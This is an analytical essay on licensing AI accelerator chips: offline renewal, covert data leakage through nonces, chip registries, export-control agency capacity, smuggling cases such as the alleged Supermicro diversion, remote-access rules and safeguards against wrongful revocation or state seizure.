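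With challenge-response licensing, a data center has to send data out at every renewal. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which comes to 1 gigabyte for 100,000 chips if the figure is per chip. That seems low for the full design, because 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 security blocks if each produces a 16-byte nonce. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send out 160 kilobytes, and the whole site would send 16 gigabytes. Either total fits on a USB stick. The firmware version needs just one nonce per chip, or 1.6 megabytes for the site.

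Restarts are a bigger practical problem than file size, because a restarted challenge-response chip has to wait for the courier. If a courier leaves once a week and returns the next day, the average wait is 4.5 days. If each chip runs for an average of 30 days between restarts, about 13% of the chips, or 13,000 at this site, would be idle at any time. A chip with a spare stored license could restart immediately.

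### Could nonces hide secrets?

Petrie acknowledges that exporting nonces may worry operators of air-gapped data centers, because someone could use them to smuggle out data. A security officer can read an ordinary document before it leaves the building, but cannot distinguish a nonce from well-encrypted data by inspecting the file, because both should look random.

At 1 gigabyte a month, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 83 years. At 16 gigabytes a month, it would take just over five. But an encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, so it would fit in two nonces. A gigabyte could hold the text of more than a thousand novels. Keys, research results and classified documents are therefore more at risk than the weights.

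An attacker could steal data by infecting the server that collects the nonces and having it replace some of them with encrypted secrets. The authority would sign the false nonces, but the resulting licenses wouldn't work on any chip, so staff would notice that some blocks had stayed locked. By then the secrets would already have left. A rigged random number generator inside the chip would be harder to detect, because it could issue encrypted data as the chip's real nonces and the licenses would work normally. For this, the attacker would have to sabotage the chip's design or manufacture, and would also need access to the file of nonces once it was outside.

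Several precautions could reduce the risk:

- **A fixed format.** The file should contain one nonce per block, in order of serial number, and nothing else. Otherwise the order alone could carry a message. There are enough ways to arrange 10,000 nonces to encode about 15 kilobytes.
- **Inspection of the hardware.** The site's own experts could review the design of the random number generator and take apart a sample of chips. This is the best defense against a rigged generator, but it is slow and can't cover every chip.
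- **Nonces built from counters.** If each nonce is a block's ID followed by a count of the licenses it has used, staff can predict every nonce and stop any file that doesn't match.
- **Scrambling at the exit.** A computer that the site trusts could combine each nonce with a secret random number, using a one-way calculation called a hash, and send out only the result. The authority would sign the result. The chip would receive the secret number with the license and repeat the calculation. Data hidden in the original nonce would be unreadable outside, and an old license still wouldn't work.

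Counters solve the leakage problem, but they could let operators stockpile licenses again. If staff can predict the next nonce, so can the authority, which could then sign licenses without any data leaving the site. Scrambling keeps the protection against stockpiling, so it looks better where the authority wants fast revocation. Every block would have to calculate a hash, though, and engineers would have to check that the extra step didn't introduce a new flaw.

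None of these precautions hides how many chips a site has. An authority that signs licenses for 100,000 chips knows roughly how much computing power the site has, and frequent requests could reveal how often the chips restart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that information about government and military capabilities is especially sensitive. A military site might therefore object even to stored licenses if a foreign government helped run the authority.

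### Alternatives to frequent deliveries

The simplest alternative is a longer license term. With 60-day licenses and a monthly courier, a site could miss a delivery and keep running for another 30 days. But its chips could also keep running for up to 60 days after a license was refused, compared with seven days for the connected high-risk site in the earlier example.

A sealed issuer, a tamper-resistant device inside the data center, would avoid most deliveries. It would hold a signing key that the local chips accept and a limited amount of running time to grant them. Nvidia's local license server does a similar job for virtual GPUs, but the customer controls that server. The sealed issuer would answer the chips' nonces over the internal network, so restarted chips wouldn't have to wait for a courier. When it needed more running time, it would produce a 16-byte nonce for the authority to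 sign. Someone could copy that nonce onto paper as 32 characters, which would leave almost no room to carry out stolen data.

The issuer's budget determines how long the site can run after the authority refuses to renew it. A budget of 6 million chip-days would be enough to run all 100,000 chips for 60 days. If someone seized the site and ran only a tenth of the chips, the same budget would last 600 days. The authority could prevent this by giving the budget an expiry date, but the issuer would then need a clock that its owner couldn't slow. Protecting that one clock should be easier than protecting a clock on each of the 100,000 chips.

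The device would also be an obvious target. A thief who extracted its signing key could license every chip that accepted the key, so each site should use a different key. The device could break, too. HP warns that customers will lose their licenses and have to contact support if the machine hosting their local license server is destroyed. An air-gapped data center would therefore need a second issuer. If both issuers held a full budget, the chips could run twice as long after a refusal, so the authority should divide the budget between them.

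Instead of a courier, an inspector could deliver the next set of licenses after checking that the chips were still there and looking for tampering. This would give the authority better evidence than a file of nonces, which can't prove where a chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter arrangement for an international agreement, in which inspectors initially have ongoing physical access to the chips, and suggest that offline licensing could reduce the inspectors' work. But less frequent visits would require longer licenses. If inspectors came every 90 days and the authority allowed a month for delays, a chip could run for 120 days after its last renewal.

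Operators of secret sites may not want to let inspectors in. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires a continuous escort for anyone without the highest clearance. An escort might be acceptable for an inspector from the site's own government, but much less so for one from a rival state.

Governments could also exempt their own sites. The CNAS plan to start with exported chips would leave domestic classified data centers outside the scheme at first. This makes sense if the aim is to stop smuggling, since these sites already have guards and strict access rules. But if someone stole an exempt chip, the authority couldn't stop it from working.

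It would also be hard to decide which sites qualify for an exemption. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI labs, plans to run its cloud inside secure government-accredited facilities. Amazon has launched a cloud for contractors' classified work, according to Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. An exemption for "government sites" could therefore cover private companies' chips in private companies' buildings. Under an international agreement, a state could escape the limits by declaring a data center secret.

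| Arrangement | Longest running time after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 60-day licenses with a monthly courier | 60 days |
| Sealed issuer with a 60-day budget and no expiry date | About 60 days for all chips, or 600 for a tenth of them |
| Inspector every 90 days with 120-day licenses | 120 days |
| Exemption | No limit |

These are running times at full use, and they leave out delays in delivery.

A government could instead run a separate license authority for its classified sites. Petrie's proposal to give different batches of chips different keys would make this possible, as long as the government ordered its chips in advance. A stolen chip would still stop working, and no outsider would learn how many chips the government had. But only that government could refuse renewal, so the arrangement would protect against theft without assuring other countries that the government was keeping an agreement.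 For commercial sites that protect model weights, a sealed issuer with an expiring budget looks like the best compromise, because it handles restarts and sends almost nothing out of the site.

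## Renewing licenses for millions of chips

Most data centers are connected, so software can renew their licenses without a courier or a sealed issuer. The difficulty there is the number of chips. For each renewal, the license authority must decide whether the owner may keep running the chip, then sign and deliver the license. Signing and delivery are easy even for tens of millions of chips. Deciding is harder because it depends on accurate records and sometimes on an official's judgment.

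One organization could approve licenses and another could deliver them. In the 2024 paper, Petrie advises against letting chipmakers approve licenses, because they might accept a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of refusing. Chipmakers could still deliver licenses from servers they already run, because delivery doesn't require the signing key.

### Signing and delivery

If ten million chips each renew once a week, the authority must produce an average of about 17 signatures a second (10,000,000 ÷ 604,800). Even if all the requests arrived within the same hour, it would have to produce only about 2,800 a second.

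The 2025 hardware design needs far more signatures because every security block gets its own license. Renewing the licenses twice a day for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each takes 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it takes about 231,000 a second.

Petrie recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without releasing the key. Thales advertises more than 20,000 elliptic-curve operations a second for one of its modules, and Petrie's main block design checks elliptic-curve signatures. At that speed, two modules could handle the 1,000-block example, and 12 could handle 10,000 blocks per chip. If six regulators had to sign every license, each would need its own 12, or 72 in all. The advertised speed is probably optimistic, but even at a tenth of it the total would be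 720, which is affordable for a scheme covering a million accelerators.

Public certificate authorities already issue certificates at the rate the simpler designs would need. Let's Encrypt (2025) often issues ten million certificates a day, or about 116 a second. Weekly licenses for ten million chips would require a seventh of that rate. The 1,000-block example would require about 200 times Let's Encrypt's rate, so the speed of the modules is the best evidence of whether that design is feasible.

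Delivering the licenses isn't a bottleneck either. If each nonce is 16 bytes and each signature is 64, the 1,000-block example requires transferring 160 gigabytes a day, an average of 15 megabits a second, which a home broadband connection could carry.

### How many chips there are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. About half were Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that for most of the underlying estimates, the high end is about twice the low end. The total includes chips that are ready to install but haven't been switched on, as well as chips that owners have since retired.

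The total is certainly higher now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the quarter before. A universal licensing scheme would have to register almost 9,000 new chips a day from this supplier alone.

A scheme that covered only exported chips would be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If the number of chips were split the same way, about 5.6 million of the 20 million would be abroad. Some of those are Huawei chips, which an American authority couldn't license.

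### The chip registry

To decide on a renewal, the authority looks the chip up in a registry. Each entry needs at least four items:

- **Identity:** the chip's device ID and, if it has its own private key, the matching public key.
- **Owner:** the company that answers for the chip.
- **Site:** the place where the authority has approved its use.
- **Status:** for example in use, in storage, under repair, stolen or scrapped.

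A chip's owner is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If the rules restricted who could use chips as well as who could own them, the registry would need a fifth item, the chip's current user, which could change within minutes because cloud companies can reassign chips that quickly. Holding the cloud company responsible for its customers would be more practical than listing them in the registry.

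Ordinary business would keep putting the registry out of date:

| Event | What the registry must record | What can happen if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | New owner and usually a new site | The authority rejects the buyer's requests |
| Repair | Temporary move to a workshop | The chip fails a location check |
| Replacement | New chip's ID and what became of the old chip | The new chip never starts |
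| Bankruptcy | Whoever now controls the chips | Nobody answers the authority's questions |
| Move between sites | New site | The chip fails a location check |

Replacing a faulty chip can cause a second problem if the manufacturer repairs the returned chip and sends it to another customer. That customer can't get a license for the chip if the registry still lists it as scrapped.

Under a licensing scheme, a paperwork mistake can stop a chip that has run lawfully for years, because the authority's software won't renew the license if the chip's record appears wrong. A mistake under ordinary export controls can delay a shipment, but chips that have already arrived keep working. If one record in 1,000 had a mistake that blocked renewal, the licenses of 20,000 out of 20 million chips would lapse. The lapses would probably cluster, since one wrong address could affect every chip at a site.

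After a renewal is refused, the owner has until the chip stops running to correct the record. With a 30-day term, a renewal every 20 days and a week's grace, that is at least 17 days. Owners should therefore be able to see their own entries, and the authority should tell them why it refused the renewal. When records conflict, the authority could also renew once more while it investigates, but this would give smugglers an extra term too.

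The US government would have to build much of this registry from scratch. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, found that information about export license applications was spread over several classified and unclassified systems, and that other agencies reviewing the applications didn't have ready access to all of it. Those systems are also built around export applications, whereas a chip registry would have to track each chip for as long as it worked.

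### When one missed renewal stops 10,000 chips

The chips in a large training run wait for one another, so one halted chip can stop the whole job. If one renewal in 100,000 fails and failures are independent, the chance that at least one chip's license will lapse in a 10,000-chip job is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 9.5%, in each renewal cycle.

The risk grows with the size and length of the job:

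| Chips in the job | Chance of a lapse in one cycle | Chance during a 100-day run with 14 weekly renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

Jobs in the last row are realistic. By June 2025 the largest AI data center had as much computing power as 300,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled about every seven months since 2024.

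With thousands of blocks per chip, a 10,000-chip job would need at least 10 million licenses per cycle. At the same failure rate, about 100 would fail each cycle. The operator's software would have to check that each chip had a complete set and request any missing licenses before the old allowance ran out.

These figures assume that each chip tries to renew only once, at the last moment. If a chip with a 30-day license first tries on day 20, it can try again every day until the license expires. If failures are independent, two in a row would happen only once in 10 billion renewals.

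Retries also help with short outages at the authority. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours on May 8, 2026, because some new certificates in its signing chain lacked a required field. A halt that short would not harm chips with ten days left on their licenses.

Retries don't help when the registry is wrong, because the authority refuses every attempt. If 1 in 100 failures has a lasting cause like this, 1 in 10 million renewals fails on every attempt. A 10,000-chip job then has a 0.1% chance of a license lapsing in each cycle, or 1.4% over 14 cycles. Once the software renews early, the accuracy of the registry matters more than the reliability of the servers.

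Spare chips cover most of the remaining failures. Even without retries, more than two of the 10,000 chips would lapse in only about one in 6,500 cycles, so two spares would nearly always be enough. The spares need valid licenses too, so they don't help if the authority has the wrong record for the whole site and refuses every chip there.

A lapse also wastes little computing time. With hourly checkpoints, an unexpected halt loses about 5,000 chip-hours of work. A 10% chance of a halt each week gives an expected weekly loss of 500 chip-hours out of 1.68 million, or 0.03%, plus the time it takes to swap the chip. The operator can avoid even this loss by watching the remaining allowances and replacing a chip at a checkpoint before its license runs out.

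Successful renewals could waste more computing time than failed ones. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip pauses between one license and the next. If each pause lasts one second and 10,000 chips running one job pause at different moments, the job stops for up to 2.8 hours in every 5.8 days, or up to 2% of the time. The firmware could avoid this by accepting the next license shortly before the current one runs out.

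### Automatic renewal or case-by-case approval

The obvious agency to run an American scheme is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licenses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 export license applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days, which its *Annual Report to Congress* describes as well within the 90-day legal benchmark. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, compares the 62 days with an average of 38 in 2023 and blames the bureau's current leaders. BIS reported an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the slowdown came before they took over.

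The average may still understate the wait, because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. The US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that trade with China, found in a survey that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Even for permission to export to allies such as Canada and Japan, chip companies waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026).

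BIS has few people to spare for a new task. GAO counted 218 funded positions in 2024 in the division that reviews applications, one more than in 2013. That is about 140 applications a year per position, although some staff write regulations instead. The bureau last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, asked Congress in July 2026 for a much larger budget, mostly for enforcement. The request would add 370 enforcement positions and only 38 for engineers and technical experts who help with licensing decisions and enforcement cases (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Meanwhile, the licensing work is growing because a Commerce rule announced in November requires export licenses for AI chips going to five more countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

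If officials had to approve every weekly renewal for ten million chips, they would make 520 million decisions a year, about 17,000 times as many as BIS made in 2025. If they instead approved whole sites each month, and the chips were spread over 5,000 sites, they would make 60,000 decisions a year, still about twice the bureau's 2025 total. At 62 days per decision, a 30-day license would expire well before officials decided whether to renew it.

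Case-by-case approval would also make chips depend on the government staying open. The federal shutdown in late 2025 lasted 43 days and slowed the review of export licenses. With a 30-day term and a seven-day grace period, no chip can run for more than 37 days without a renewal. If a 43-day shutdown stopped all approvals, every licensed chip would stop running before the shutdown ended.

Renewal therefore has to be automatic by default. Officials would make the first decision about an owner and site, then handle only exceptions. But automatic renewal weakens the main advantage of licensing, which is that the authority can stop a chip by doing nothing. If software renews the license of every chip that nobody has reported, a smuggled chip keeps running until someone reports it.

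A better rule is to renew a license automatically only when the chip supplies fresh evidence that software can check, such as a request signed with the chip's own key and a recent location check. If the chip can't supply this evidence, its license lapses without any action by an official. Software can run these checks often enough to keep the evidence fresh. For example, Let's Encrypt plans to stop issuing certificates based on website checks more than seven hours old by 2028.

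Officials would still have to handle honest owners whose chips fail these checks. If one chip in 10,000 failed each week, ten million chips would produce 52,000 failures a year, more than the number of applications BIS processed in 2025. Many of these failures could be grouped, since a resale of 500 chips is one case. But the authority might have only 17 days to settle each case before the chips stopped, and BIS now takes 62 days on average to process an export license.

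## Revoking licenses after chips are diverted

Some of the chips that fail a renewal check will have been smuggled. The authority revokes these chips' permission to run through non-renewal, which means it marks them in its registry, signs no more licenses for them and lets their current licenses expire.

The alternative is a blocklist, a signed list of chips that must stop, which the authority sends to the chips. Each chip halts if it finds its own ID on the list. Like any off signal, a blocklist stops a connected chip quickly, but a professional smuggler would keep the list from reaching the chip. It also stops only the chips that the authority already knows about, whereas non-renewal can stop an unreported chip if each renewal requires fresh evidence.

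### From diversion to shutdown

If the authority renews every chip that nobody has reported, stopping a smuggled one takes five steps:

1. Diversion: smugglers move the chip.
2. Detection: someone notices that chips are missing or in the wrong hands.
3. Identification: the authority works out which device IDs are involved.
4. Decision: officials conclude that the evidence justifies refusing renewal.
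5. Waiting: the chip uses up its residual operating time.

A shorter license term reduces only the time a chip keeps running after the decision to revoke its license. With a 30-day term, a renewal every 20 days and a week's grace, that time averages 27 days. The seven-day license suggested earlier for high-risk sites, renewed daily, cuts it to six and a half. If detection, identification and decision together take ten days, the chip's total running time after diversion falls from 37 days to about 17. If they take 300 days, it falls from 327 to about 307, a reduction of only 6%.

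### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

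The broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and the manager is still at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Much of the story is therefore still an allegation.

*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's own compliance staff had doubts about the buyer, held up shipments and started audits. The defendants allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that the buyer had enough data center space. For an audit in August 2025, they set out nonworking replica servers in a warehouse, and the compliance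 team recorded 2,107 servers. In December, before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the replicas.

The table compares these events with two versions of a licensing scheme. In both versions, the chips follow the 30-day schedule above and renewed their licenses just before they left in mid-May, and nobody breaks the lock.

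| Date | What happened | If the buyer's request is enough to renew | If renewal also needs a location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Servers leave for China | Chips run on their current licenses | Chips run on their current licenses |
| Late June 2025 | Servers are in China | Buyer has renewed, and chips keep running | Last chip halts |
| August 2025 | Auditors see replicas | Chips keep running | Chips stay halted |
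| December 2025 | Commerce inspects | Chips keep running if the replicas pass | Chips stay halted |
| March 19, 2026 | Court unseals the indictment | Authority refuses renewal | Chips stay halted |
| April 5–25, 2026 | | Chips halt | Chips stay halted |

If the authority had waited for the indictment, the chips would have run for about 335 days on average after leaving. Seven-day licenses would have cut that by about 20 days, whereas a reliable location check would have cut it by about 300. The delay in detection was probably shorter than the indictment date suggests, since officials were suspicious enough to inspect in December. But even if they had refused renewal that month, the chips would already have run for seven months.

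Licensing could also have made the inspections harder to fool. A replica can carry a genuine serial number on a sticker, but it can't sign a nonce with the private key inside the missing chip. An inspector who asked every chip for a signature and timed the replies would have learned which ones were gone. The timing matters because a replica could pass the nonce over the internet to the real chip in China. Relabeling the hardware wouldn't change its device ID. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Houston case allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN.

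### When suspicion comes early but proof doesn't

Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers in June. Commerce later paused its inquiry after a request from the Justice Department, and no charges against Megaspeed had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

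Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). This supports the case for operating licenses, because a customer can get around a manufacturer's refusal to sell by buying elsewhere, but a license authority could refuse to renew a chip's license no matter who sold it. The authority would still have had to decide whether suspicion was enough to refuse renewal, and it might have waited more than a year for stronger evidence.

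Court cases leave out undiscovered smuggling schemes, which suggests that the typical delay is longer than the records show. Some attempts fail early. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that, after another indictment involving Supermicro servers, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers had failed its customer checks and received no GPUs from the company. But for chips that get past the seller, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to delays of months, so choosing between a weekly and a monthly license matters much less than finding the chips.

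### Would smuggled chips become worthless?

Petrie writes that stolen or smuggled chips "would be rendered useless without a valid license". That is true if the lock works, but a smuggled chip may have a valid license or may not need one, so licensing makes smuggled chips worthless only if several other conditions are also met.

Revoking a license would only disable a smuggled chip that contains a license check. Chips sold before the scheme don't have one, including those already smuggled into China. Petrie suggests compelling owners to install licensing firmware, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. A smuggler's customer would ignore all three. Nvidia says it already gives diverted systems no service or support, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, so threatening to withdraw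 the warranty would have no effect. Old chips would probably become more valuable on the black market once new ones needed licenses, although their advantage would shrink as newer chips improved.

For revocation to work, the buyer must also be unable to break the lock. A well-funded buyer probably could break a firmware check, since one successful physical attack can defeat it.

Renewals would have to stop once a chip was diverted, but a front company can prevent this by requesting licenses in its own name and forwarding them to China. Petrie recognizes that smuggled chips would need false license applications and suggests that applications could ask for the chip's location and purpose. The answers would be weak evidence, because someone who will forge shipping documents will also forge a license application. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a California businessman with smuggling more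 than $300 million worth of servers to China, allegedly using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Renewal therefore has to depend on a location check or an inspection, and either can be too loose to catch a diverted chip. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that a chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server that timed it. The Chinese city of Kunming is about 1,300 kilometers from Bangkok, so a chip in Kunming could in principle pass a 10-millisecond check run from Bangkok. A limit of 5 milliseconds would rule Kunming out and should still be easy for a chip in Bangkok to meet. If the authority relies on inspections instead, it should choose the inspector and the date itself, and have the inspector test the chips electronically.

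Even weak checks would make smuggling harder. The Supermicro defendants allegedly had to deceive people twice, during an audit and a Commerce Department inspection several months apart. If licenses had to be renewed every 20 days, a front company would have to repeat the deception about 18 times a year for as long as the chips ran, and an employee could end it at any time by reporting it.

The use a buyer could get from the chip before its license lapsed would also have to be worth little. Thirty-seven days is 2% of a five-year working life, so few people would pay much for that. But 335 days is 18%, and a chip's first year is its most valuable because newer chips soon outperform it. A buyer who expected a front company to last that long might pay a good price.

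Finally, a halted chip would need to have little resale value. Someone might buy it for parts, or store it in the hope that a thief would publish the authority's signing key. A dishonest dealer could sell it to a buyer who didn't know its history. So it is too strong to call halted chips "worthless", even new ones with a sound lock and a good location check. Licensing could still lower their price a lot, which may be enough to put many smugglers out of business. It would also work on chips that law enforcement can't reach. Operation Gatekeeper, an American investigation, seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, but American officers can't seize chips already in China.

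### Chips that never move

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. It can send its data to an overseas data center, train a model there and download the result. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so they pass every location check. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of selling this kind of remote access to Chinese companies.

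The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips through an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs an export license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

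"Large" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work as one system count together toward the threshold.

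The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center buys chips for local customers and starts renting them to a Chinese company two years later, its owner or operator then needs an export license. Data centers that already provided such services have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one, or they "face future export restrictions". That penalty could stop a data center from buying more chips, but it would leave the installed ones running. If the installed chips needed operating licenses, the authority could stop them too by refusing to renew those licenses.

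But the authority would first have to find out who was using the chips, and nothing in a chip reveals a customer's parent company. Purpose matters too, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what social media users see. A Chinese company could lawfully rent 1,000 H100s to recommend videos, but if it used the same chips to train a large language model, the data center would be in breach unless it had an export license.

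The authority could require operators to declare their large customers and those customers' owners at each renewal, then compare the declarations with bank and billing records. The rule already requires data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Checking the declarations would catch careless operators more reliably than dishonest ones, who could rent through an intermediary. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A registry that listed only the US-based company would not show its owners or the companies that received the chips.

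It would also be hard to decide which chips to refuse to license. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips and rents 2,000 of them to a barred customer. If the authority refuses those 2,000, the company can move the customer to others within minutes. Refusing all 10,000 would also cut off every lawful customer at the site, though the threat of this might make the company obey. Operating licenses could therefore heavily penalize a company for renting chips remotely to barred customers, but they provide no way to detect such rentals.

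### Protecting owners from wrongful revocation

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases suggest different answers to how much proof the authority should need. Supermicro's co-founder is due in court in May 2027, two years after the $510 million in shipments, and the chips would have kept running all that time if the authority had waited for a verdict. But if it had acted on the first suspicion, it could have shut down all of Megaspeed's chips in 2024, and almost two years later no charges against the company had been reported.

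A two-stage standard would be a reasonable compromise. Officials could suspend renewals on specific evidence, such as chips missing from an inspection, but would need a stronger case to refuse them permanently. A failed location check could suspend a license automatically, as long as the owner could restore it by passing another check.

The evidence should also identify particular chips. EconoTimes reports that a Taiwanese indictment of August 2026 alleges that 74 of 130 servers entered China. If an authority knew the total but not the serial numbers, it would have to stop all 130 servers or none, unless it could find out which servers remained. To do that, it could give the owner a week to have every remaining server sign a nonce in front of an inspector, then refuse licenses only to the servers that didn't appear.

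The owner should get notice on the day of the decision to revoke, with the reason and a list of the chips. Under challenge-response, this notice doesn't let a smuggler stock up on licenses. But it can hurt a criminal investigation by alerting the suspects, so prosecutors might want the licensing authority to keep renewing the smuggled chips' licenses for a while. The law would have to limit such requests, or the chips could end up running for longer than the smuggler could have managed alone.

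An appeal may take longer than the 17 days an owner can count on before the chips stop. During the appeal, the authority could issue seven-day licenses to chips that kept passing location checks at their approved site. A smuggler with chips in China would gain nothing by appealing, because those chips would fail the checks. But an operator accused of renting to a barred customer could keep its chips running, since they never left the site, so the authority should hear those appeals first.

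Later buyers may know nothing about a chip's past. Suppose a hospital buys eight used accelerators from a dealer, and the authority discovers a year later that they were stolen. Refusing to renew their licenses would punish the hospital while the thief kept the money. The authority could prevent most of these cases by letting buyers look up a chip's status before they pay. If the authority had approved the sale, it should normally keep renewing the licenses while a court settled who owned the chips. If an honest buyer is in a country where the chips may not go, renewal would defeat the export rule, so the buyer could only try to recover the price from the seller.

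The authority should treat ownership disputes differently from smuggling. If a cloud company goes bankrupt, a lender and a landlord may both claim its chips. The authority should keep renewing the chips' licenses at their approved site until a court decides, because otherwise either side could shut down the other's business by filing a complaint.

A new license restarts a wrongly halted chip but doesn't recover the lost computing time. If a mistake halted 10,000 chips for 30 days, the owner would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, worth $14.4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The authority should pay for losses caused by its own wrong records or by a suspension without proper evidence, but not when the owner failed to report moving the chips. The authority would have little reason to check its facts before refusing a license if it never had to pay, but it might hesitate to refuse a real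 smuggler if it had to pay for every reversed decision.

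## Licenses as protection against seizure by a host state

A host government can take over a whole data center, whereas a smuggler has to get the chips out. The government could send in soldiers, nationalize the company that runs the site, or order the staff to run the chips for the state. Operating licenses might deter this, because the seized chips would soon stop working as their licenses expired.

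### American chips in the Gulf

The largest clusters of American chips outside the United States may soon be in the Persian Gulf states. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, is developing it. The first part, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a gigawatt could power about a million chips of that class. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Saudi government-backed company Humain has said it plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

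The United States attached security terms to these exports and has since dropped some of them. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42 also agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

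Since July 10, 2026, a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), has let the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without an export license. The rule gives two Emirati AI companies until April 6, 2027 to become American companies or apply again. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, note that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. None of the published terms appears to let the United States halt chips already installed.

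Neither Gulf state has given any public sign that it plans to seize anything, and the UAE is a close American defense partner. But many governments and alliances end within the lifetime of a data center. So far the physical danger has come from Iran, whose attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain.

### Why a seizure might gain little

Without licenses, a government that seized 100,000 accelerators could run them for perhaps five years, though without the manufacturer's support. With the 30-day licenses in the earlier examples, it could run them for 17 to 37 days. It would also risk losing access to new chips. A government that knew this beforehand would have little reason to seize the site for its computing power.

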